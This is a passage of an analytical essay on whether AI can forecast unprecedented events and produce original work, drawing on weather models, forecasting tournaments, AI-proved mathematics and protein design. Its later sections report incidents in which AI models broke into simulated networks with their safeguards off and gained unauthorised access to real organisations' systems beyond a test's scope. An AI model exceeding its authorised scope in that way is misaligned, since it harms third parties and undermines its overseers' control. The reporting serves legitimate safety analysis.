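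Wessel and colleagues identified records by comparison with the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have been no hotter than temperatures in its training data. In *Beyond the record* (2026), Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only records more extreme than anything from 1979 to 2021. Four AI ensembles still outperformed the physics-based one on heat and cold at almost every lead time. As the records became more extreme, the AI ensembles' advantage shrank for wind but grew for heat, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast too many very large heat records.

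These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can't forecast events with no local precedent. They don't refute Sun and colleagues, because a day near 40°C is extraordinary in London but not in Seville, and the models may have learned about such heat from hotter places.

AI forecasts of cyclones still have mixed results. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located about 90% of them better than the physics-based ensemble did, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were ahead of leading models by an average of a day or more, so its three-day forecast was about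 as good as another model's two-day forecast. It did this with much coarser atmospheric data than regional models use, so some of the earlier weakness probably came from the models' training data.

### Good predictions without the law behind them

A physics-based model can forecast events beyond past records because its equations still hold for them. An AI model that learned the equations from data would have the same advantage. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models learn such equations in a much simpler case, the orbits of planets.

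They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems outside its training data, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is

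F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fitted them and got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the formulas, the force did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

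The transformer could continue an orbit but had not learned the rule that produces orbits. The same can happen with a board game. Networks trained on the moves of Othello games nearly always predicted legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues had one reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts had a similar flaw. Within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, the winds and pressures didn't balance as physics requires, even in the version trained on every storm, which forecast the storms' strength fairly well. So accurate predictions of familiar cases are weak evidence that a model will correctly predict a new kind of case, such as a spacecraft that fires its engine.

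But people also predicted orbits before they knew the force behind them. Johannes Kepler published his ellipses in 1609, and Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. The failure also depends on how researchers set up the training. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) had a transformer predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to its training data, and it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. The experiment shows that a network can get from orbits to forces with a few general assumptions and no formula for gravity. But Liu and colleagues already knew which law they were looking for, so it doesn't show that AI would find an unknown one.

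### Questions about the coming months

Forecasting tournaments test AI on politics, business and other human affairs. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which AI systems estimate the probability of events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in any training data. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

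Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best AI model in its sample scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close around November 2026.

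By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the best system, from the company Cassi AI. The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

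The human results in this comparison are out of date. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this reason. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

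Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen, and forecasters receive the current market price. A good score on these questions may therefore largely reflect the judgment of the people who set the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than that price on market questions, and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. With 527 forecasters being tested, any one of them would need a very large lead to rule out luck, so this doesn't show that nobody added anything.

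Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hides its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems, or bots, in its tournaments. In early 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. The best bots' combined forecast scored 1.25 points below the professionals', with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20.03 points behind.

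Nine of the ten professionals still finished with a higher total than any single bot. The bots used models from early 2026 or before, and AI has improved since. Even so, the two tournaments show that AI can forecast events that happen after its training ends. On questions of this kind, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best people.

### Someone has already listed the outcomes

Metaculus questions have asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets or, as Epoch AI explains, generates them automatically from databases. In every case, someone has already thought of the event and decided what would count as it happening, so the forecaster only has to supply numbers.

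These tests ask about new events, but the possible outcomes are listed in advance. In 2019, tournament organizers could have asked whether French electricity demand would fall sharply the next spring, and a good forecaster might have given this a small but sensible probability. It would have been harder to think of a national lockdown as a reason to ask. Critics can therefore accept all these scores and still say that AI can't foresee what nobody has listed.

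Tournaments could test this by having people and AI systems each list specific events that others are likely to overlook, then counting how many happen. If the people's lists were much better, the critics would have evidence for a human advantage. Current tournaments provide no such evidence because the question writers come up with the events for both sides.

Average scores can also hide a failure to foresee rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 possible attacks a 1% chance, and one of them happens. The average Brier score is about 0.01, which looks excellent, although the forecaster gave no useful warning. A forecaster who gave the attack that happened a 50% chance and the others 1% would score about 0.003. The difference between these scores is less than half the gap between AI and the superforecasters in early 2026.

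Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Good human forecasters do the same, and it usually improves their scores. But this approach assumes stability, so it will make a forecaster slow to predict a sudden change.

### Why intelligence agencies will still be surprised

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, thinks such breaks will continue to surprise governments. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he gives the example of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The United States flew no spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because they believed it had never done anything like that before. Brenner says a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

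The weather experiments partly support this. A model with no examples of comparable storms missed the strongest ones, but examples from another ocean helped. The United States had recently put its own missiles in Turkey, so a system that also learned from American behaviour might have taken the possibility of Soviet missiles in Cuba more seriously. This is only an analogy, and nobody has shown that AI can apply what it learns about one government to another as well as it does between oceans. Human analysts made the mistake, so the case doesn't show that human judgment is better.

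Some of Brenner's other examples are about people who ignore warnings. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they considered such an attack too improbable. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Brenner is right that a better forecast doesn't help someone who won't believe it, but that doesn't limit what AI can foresee.

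Brenner's strongest point is that governments react to one another. Forecasting rain doesn't change the rain, but an enemy who learns that a forecast has exposed an attack can change the plan, plant false information or use AI to look for a weakness in the forecast. Neither the weather tests nor the tournaments measure performance against such an opponent. But Brenner goes too far when he calls the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". Forecasters have scored far better than 0.25 on questions about politics and business, so at least some of that future can be quantified a few months ahead.

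### Limits on every forecaster

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general argument in a working paper on whether AI could make central planning work. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes his view that AI can't predict outcomes that depend on too many variables to measure, such as a coin toss, and will have even more trouble with complex systems. He takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1964 that in a complex enough system nobody can explain why events happened or predict what will happen next.

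Sunstein's main evidence is a competition in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict how families with unmarried parents would fare over the following year. The teams had years of detailed data on each family, but he says their models did only slightly better than chance. He concludes that too many things shape a life for anyone to predict it closely. He gives falling in love as another example, since whether two people are attracted to each other may depend on that morning's weather as well as on their childhoods.

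Sunstein's view is compatible with the tournament results, because he allows that AI might give accurate probabilities even for complex systems, and might forecast better than people do. He doubts, however, that the range of likely outcomes can always be narrowed. AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, but neither can predict what will happen in most individual lives.

Sunstein says that AI will struggle for lack of data and "not because it is AI", so his argument doesn't support the foresight claim as a claim about AI in particular. Even better data may improve forecasts only modestly. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, cite research that puts the limit for reliable severe weather forecasts at about two weeks. Measuring the atmosphere in ten times finer detail would add only three to five days.

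These limits depend little on whether an event is new. Nobody can predict whether an ordinary shower will fall on Dubai on a given day next month, though the city has had many. But two AI models forecast the city's unprecedented 2024 storm about a week ahead.

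## Producing new things: what AI systems have made

Whether AI can predict inventions depends on whether the origination claim, that AI cannot produce anything new, is true. The claim dates back to at least 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

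Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he had hurried when working out what to expect. But he thought the objection relied on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication doesn't immediately know what 7,919 times 6,841 is.

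The multiplication example also shows why a surprising result may not be original. A pocket calculator can give an answer that nobody expected, because nobody had done the calculation, but few people would call that answer original.

Luck can also produce surprises. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) discusses Berys Gaut's example of someone who knocks over some paints and happens to make a beautiful and original picture. Gaut says this person was not creative, and many philosophers conclude that creativity requires a conscious intention. Pearson and colleagues disagree. They think creativity is an ability, and they judge it by whether the same person or machine would produce new and valuable things in other circumstances too. They consider a conscious intention good evidence of this ability, but not the only evidence.

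This standard seems right for the origination claim, which is about what machines can produce, not whether they deserve praise. One surprising result might be an accident, but a long series of them would be hard to explain that way.

### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with things that are new, surprising and valuable, and divided it into three kinds. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a cook first added chilli to chocolate. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, which makes previously inconceivable ideas possible, as when nineteenth-century geometers dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

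Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that AI agents have the first two kinds but not the third. They grant that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions and spotting the pattern behind them. But they think a language model stays within the ways of thinking found in human text, because it produces words and actions according to what is likely in that text. They think the same limit applies to any new tools an agent writes for itself, since the same model produces them.

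The weak point in this argument is that developers also reward models for correct answers after training them on text. If an odd step leads to a correct proof, the reward makes such steps more likely, even if no person would have written them. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow for this exception but give it little weight. Their paper dates from April 2026, before the year's largest mathematical results.

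### Telling novelty from noise

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on how the machine works. An observer watches a system produce a series of things and uses the record so far to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T from the first t items, and let E be the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after it, there is some later item T′ with

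E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

So an observer who stops learning will always have something harder to predict ahead. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means a longer record always makes the same item easier to predict. A system that passes both tests is open-ended for that observer.

Suppose four machines each print one number a day. An observer who knows how each machine works makes the prediction with the smallest expected squared error, shown in the table.

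| Machine | Day 10, after seeing 5 days | Day 20, after seeing 5 days | Day 10, after seeing 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prints 1 or −1 at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prints the number of the day, with a random plus or minus sign | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Adds 1 to the previous day's number or subtracts 1, at random | 5 | 15 | 1 |

The machine that repeats itself fails the first test because its output never becomes harder to predict. Ordinary noise, in the second row, fails both. The third machine produces noise that keeps getting louder. It passes the first test but fails the second, because nine days of records are no more useful than five.

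The last machine passes both tests, although hardly anyone would call a random walk creative. The definition from Hughes and colleagues allows for this because each observer chooses which errors count, and so which features of the output are interesting. It rules out repetition and pure noise, but someone still has to judge whether the results are worth having. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* treats hardware noise as a possible basis for novelty but acknowledges that noise alone isn't enough. It suggests asking whether a system would behave differently without the noise, since the noise contributes nothing if the behavior would be the same.

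Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is watching. A mouse can't learn from a machine that keeps designing aircraft, and an alien who already knows everything about flight finds nothing new in the designs, but an engineering student could find them both new and instructive. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as open-ended for people. Players improved by studying its games, but with further training it kept finding strategies that beat them. It could do this only in Go. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that the language models of the time were not yet open-ended, and that training on ever larger fixed collections of text probably wouldn't make them so.

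### How an image model leaves its training data

The standard theory of diffusion models, a kind of image generator, predicts that an ideal one would only return copies of its training pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The best possible noise remover would compare the noisy picture with every training picture and move it towards the ones most likely to be under the noise. As the noise cleared, only one training picture would remain likely, and the model would output a copy of it.

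In practice, diffusion models mostly don't reproduce whole pictures from their training data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, 2024) explains why for a simple class of them. Networks in this class decide how to change each pixel by looking only at a small patch around it, and they apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. Because they can't compare whole pictures, the best they can do is move each patch towards a similar patch from somewhere in the training data. Neighbouring patches may follow different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic that fits together locally but matches no training picture as a whole.

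If a picture had ten separate regions, and each could come from any of 1,000 training pictures, there would be 10³⁰ possible mosaics. Neighbouring patches have to agree where they overlap, so the true number is smaller, but it is still enormous.

Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into a formula that needs no trained network, only the training pictures and a setting for the patch size at each step. They gave the formula and real networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. On four standard image collections, the formula typically accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in the real networks' pixels. It also helps explain why image models sometimes draw people with too many fingers or limbs, since each patch looks right but there is no check on the total number.

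The theory fit less closely, at about 77%, for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. Today's leading models rely heavily on attention, and the theory doesn't cover language. It still shows that training on examples doesn't confine a model to those examples. The novelty it describes is Boden's combinational kind, and it comes from a limit on the network rather than from the random starting noise, since a network that removed noise perfectly would still turn the same noise into copies of its training examples.

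### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for AI output that is more than a mosaic of existing work, because experts know which questions are open and a computer can check a proof. Quanta Magazine calls a result from May 2026 the first historically significant proof by an AI model. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat sheet. Four points can form four such pairs in a square, or five in a suitable diamond. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to find arrangements that exceed his limit. Human mathematicians improved on the result considerably within weeks.

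In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems like that of a manager who has to give each employee one of 50 shifts. Each rule links two employees, such as Ann and Ben, so that any shift for Ann allows exactly one shift for Ben. If every rule can be satisfied at once, the manager can easily do it by choosing a shift for Ann, following the rules from person to person, and trying another shift for Ann if two rules clash.

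Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes extremely hard if even a few rules have to be broken. With enough different shifts, it is NP-hard to distinguish a case where 99% of the rules can hold at once from one where no more than 1% can, so a fast method for doing this would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. People were also making progress in the area. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI proof and hurried to publish a milestone result of their own first.

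The AI proof seems to use an unusual code. Proofs of this kind write each choice in a redundant code, so that a spot check of a few symbols can reveal an inconsistency. The "long code", for example, records a choice among 50 shifts by answering every possible yes-or-no question about it, which takes 2⁵⁰ symbols. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI proof uses neither the long code nor the known "short code", but "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. She still suspects that a more natural code might also work.

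On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about shapes with flat sides. On a cube, an ant that walks only along edges can get from any corner to any other in at most three steps. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and Warren Hirsch asked in the 1950s whether the number of sides minus the number of dimensions is always enough steps. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that needs about 5% more. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions, such as the square or cube of the number of sides, is always enough, and most experts weren't confident of either answer.

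OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is enough. The result holds even if the ant can cross a whole face in one step, as long as the face's dimension doesn't grow too fast. It also means that the classic form of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems by moving from corner to corner, cannot be fast in every case. Huiberts points out that real software uses tricks that this picture leaves out, so the practical effect is small.

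An AI system told Huiberts that the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. No computer could write down the coordinates of even one corner, so the model can't have found the shape by trial and error. Finding it required an idea for building such a shape and an argument about the result.

Kalai led an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, but it failed to settle the problem (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). In 2015 and 2016 he led another on the sunflower conjecture, which says roughly that a large enough collection of small sets must include several in which every pair overlaps in exactly the same part. OpenAI published a proof of the sunflower conjecture on the same day.

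In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An ordinary sphere is a two-dimensional surface, and a four-dimensional sphere is the equivalent surface in five-dimensional space. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched continuously in both directions, and they are smoothly the same if the match can also avoid corners and infinitely steep places. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which matches each number with its cube. The match is continuous both ways, but the reverse function, from cubes to numbers, is infinitely steep at zero.

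That match fails the smooth test, but matching each number with itself passes, so the two lines are smoothly the same. For an "exotic" sphere, every possible match has to fail. Nobody can try them all, so a proof needs an invariant, a quantity that would have to be the same for both shapes if a smooth match existed. The main paper uses an invariant from knot theory, while the version written for the proof checker Lean takes a different route. One exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists. The accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

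### What kind of novelty the proofs have

The unit-distance result fits Boden's combinational kind of creativity, since it applied known ideas to a problem where people hadn't used them. The exotic spheres and the huge shapes are mainly exploratory, because they are new objects of kinds that mathematicians had defined long before. John Milnor, for example, found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956.

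Moshkovitz's "bizarre code" is the best candidate for transformational creativity, because it is a new kind of tool and not just a new answer. Its effect on how people think depends on whether they can use it for other problems. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs, and Moshkovitz complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. A series of proofs that people can't learn from would be novel but not open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition. But AI can help people read the proofs. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and received one. Moshkovitz also thinks there is a lot to learn.

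Even if the new code only combines older ideas, it can still be original. Nearly every human proof also combines earlier ideas, and if that ruled out originality, very few mathematicians would have been original. Gasarch makes fun of the opposite view by jokingly writing that AI merely combines known ideas, unlike most mathematicians.

The results also contradict Lovelace's claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Nobody knew how to order a machine to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, because nobody knew how to prove it. People wrote the training procedure, but its orders were for learning and didn't contain the proof, just as a school curriculum doesn't contain its pupils' later discoveries. Luck is a poor explanation for hundreds of results in different fields.

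### Is mathematics a closed world?

Kauffman, Roli and their colleagues would probably answer that mathematics is a closed formal space. Every proof in Lean is a string of symbols that follows fixed rules, so a program that lists every possible text would eventually print the Unique Games proof. In their terms, the proof was prestatable even though it was unpredictable.

This is true, but it is also true of human mathematics. Santos's shape and Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture were on that endless list too. If being on it means that a result isn't really new, then people have never produced anything new in mathematics either. The list also doesn't help anyone find a proof, for the same reason that Borges's library doesn't help anyone find a true book.

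Roli and colleagues also can't consistently dismiss machine proofs on the grounds that mathematics is too closed, because they counted mathematical insight among the things that algorithms can't achieve. If mathematics is open enough to show that people have an ability machines lack, then theorems proved by machines should count too.

A better reply from critics is that people asked the questions. Erdős and Khot each recognised questions worth asking, which AI systems answered decades later. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's view that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. Solving a hard problem usually involves asking smaller questions along the way, and someone had to think of looking for the new code before finding it. But none of the results above began with an AI system posing a question that mathematicians then recognised as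 important, which would be stronger evidence of originality than another famous proof.

### Proteins that have to work in a test tube

Protein designs have to work in the physical world, not just in a formal system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and many medicines work because a protein binds, or sticks, to a particular target in the body. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to the news site UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*.

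The 89% failure rate should be judged against chance. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated in 2001 that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins of a certain length binds to ATP, a small molecule that cells use for energy. The targets were different, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too wide for luck to explain.

It is less clear how much GPT-6.2 contributed to the success. Specialised biology models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test, and such models had already designed proteins that bind. A fair test would be to give the same specialised models to a person, or to a much weaker language model, and compare the success rates.

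The possible chains are as easy to list as the possible proofs, but a list doesn't show which chains will bind to a given target. That depends on physics and has to be tested in the laboratory, so the closed-space reply is weaker here than in mathematics. Kauffman could still say that binding is a familiar function and that people had chosen it as the goal. Although the designs are new, they differ from the swim bladder, which was an existing structure that acquired a new function.

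### Sameness when nothing checks the answer

Language models look much less original when the request has no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real open-ended requests. In one example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies often gave similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases. Patel and colleagues similarly found that rival models' suggested uses for everyday objects have become more alike since 2023.

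This is good evidence against the view that a large model is automatically a source of new ideas. A person who wanted 25 fresh metaphors would do better to ask 25 friends. This lack of variety also does wider harm, because millions of people who ask for help with their writing may end up with the same river metaphor.

The experiment is weaker evidence that models can't produce anything new, because it measured what they usually write after a plain request, which is by design a likely answer. A mathematician's first thought about an open problem is probably unoriginal too. In mathematics and protein design, a system can make thousands of strange attempts and keep the few that work, because a proof checker or a laboratory test rejects the rest. Nobody has a comparable check for metaphors. The closest is to have people rate them, but people may give familiar metaphors higher ratings.

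AI-generated pictures show a similar weakness. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) gave 27 visual artists and 26 other people 12 abstract shapes. The participants imagined pictures based on the shapes, listed their ideas and drew one of them. The researchers then had a Stable Diffusion model, adjusted to imitate the style of the drawings, make pictures from the same shapes. They prompted it either with an idea from a human participant or with only a basic instruction. Then 255 people rated the pictures without knowing where they came from.

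The artists' pictures scored highest for creativity. The non-artists' pictures scored 0.42 points lower, those made by the model with human ideas scored 0.51 lower, and those made by the model on its own scored 0.97 lower. The difference between the non-artists and the model with human ideas was small enough to be due to chance.

The model on its own was 0.55 points behind people with no artistic training, and one borrowed idea closed 0.46 points of that gap. Its main problem was therefore a lack of ideas rather than drawing skill, which fits the critics' point that people had supplied the questions in mathematics. When GPT-4o rated the same pictures, its scores were higher overall and did not differ significantly between human and AI work. An AI system that relied on GPT-4o to select its best pictures would therefore have missed much of what the human raters valued.

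But the comparison favored the people, who could think of several ideas and choose the one they liked best, while the model went straight from the shape to the picture. The model was also an older image generator with little ability to reason about what to draw. A language model could list ideas and pass the best one to the image generator, but Rondini and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

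## Does the argument show that AI itself will hold no surprises?

A proof produced by AI can surprise every expert in a field while the technology as a whole develops much as people expected. Landgrebe and Smith think they can rule out a much larger surprise, the Singularity, by which they mean a point after which the development of AI becomes irreversible and uncontrollable, with unknown consequences for humanity.

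### The argument against the Singularity

- **D1.** A Singularity would require an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
- **D2.** At least early on, this AI would need people's help to achieve a series of highly complex goals, so it would have to communicate with them persuasively.
- **D3.** Only an AGI could achieve such goals.
- **D4.** So a Singularity would require an AGI.
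- **E.** An AGI is impossible, so the Singularity is impossible.

Step E is only as strong as the proof about modelling the brain. Even someone who accepts that proof can doubt the first three steps.

D1 requires more than the definition does. People could lose control of a technology without any machine designing a cleverer one. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread to thousands of machines, much faster than he had intended, and he couldn't stop it. People removed it within days, so the loss of control wasn't permanent, but the program had no intelligence.

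D2 is doubtful because AI companies don't need persuading. They want better models and already use their current ones to help build them. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that by mid-July Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

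As for D3, a system may be able to improve AI without matching people at everything. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour, such as deception, out of another model. The agents read the literature, then proposed and tested methods. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for the task. The agents had benchmark scores to aim for, which makes this task much easier than designing a more intelligent machine. Still, D3 needs an argument that some essential part of designing such a machine requires full general intelligence.

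Landgrebe and Smith's book also cites milder doubts that don't depend on AGI being impossible. The computer scientist Toby Walsh expects human-level AI within decades but thinks further improvements may bring diminishing returns. Suppose the first model designed by AI scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on some test, and each later gain is half the one before. The total gain will never exceed 20 points, however many models follow. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last, the total grows without limit. Nobody knows which pattern AI research will follow, so Walsh's doubt is a reason to think a Singularity less likely, but it doesn't prove one impossible.

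### Danger without general intelligence

The book's subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Its foreword responds to Elon Musk's warning that AI could become an immortal dictator: "Relax. Machines will not rule the world." If this is meant as a reason not to fear AI at all, it also assumes that only a human-like general intelligence could be dangerous or transform society. But steam engines transformed society and nuclear weapons could destroy much of it, though neither is intelligent.

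Landgrebe and Smith don't consistently hold this premise themselves. They reject the fear of a machine takeover, but they quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks the more plausible dangers come from software that isn't smart enough to avoid "wreaking havoc on complex human institutions". In their 2026 paper they blame AI-written code for outages, including Amazon's in March. They also expect narrow AI to bring "new and still unconceived" additions to industrial societies.

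Hacking is a good test of the premise because an attacker can shut down a hospital without holding a conversation or understanding a joke. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Until April, no model had completed even AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

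According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If its true success rate in this setup were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the 78% figure doesn't apply to a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously and advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

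Landgrebe and Smith also see reason for calm in machines' lack of will. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) summarises their view as being that every AI application rests on human intentions, even if the intention is to produce random output. But a system can pursue a person's goal by means the person never intended. In another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had supplied the goal, and it made no difference to the people affected whether the model had a will of its own.

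### Why the premises also predict surprises

The critics say that AI is unreliable outside its training distribution and that the world keeps changing in ways that distribution doesn't cover. If both are true, nobody can fully foresee what a system will do in use. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that learning systems will never stay reliable under sustained change, and that unreliability would be a reason to expect more unforeseen behaviour from AI.

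A mistake in a test setup can be enough for an AI system to surprise its developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. Attacking the targets would have been harmless if the instructions had been true. One case dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Such incidents therefore seem rare, but Anthropic did not predict them and discovered them only by searching its records afterwards.

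Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these are ordinary malfunctions, like a bridge collapse, and some of them are. But their theory also implies that no model can adequately predict a human society. The future of AI depends on what researchers discover, what investors fund and what governments allow, so by their own argument nobody can predict it in detail.

They do write that we know many things about the future of AI, because every algorithm must be something a computer can run. There is no contradiction, since we can know a limit on AI without knowing what AI will do within it. Even if AGI really were that limit, systems below it could still surprise us in many ways, including by breaking into networks.

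### What safety training carries over

Safety training tests more precisely how well people can foresee a model's behaviour. Developers can't train a model on every situation where it might do harm, so they have to hope that its good behaviour in the situations they choose carries over to the rest.

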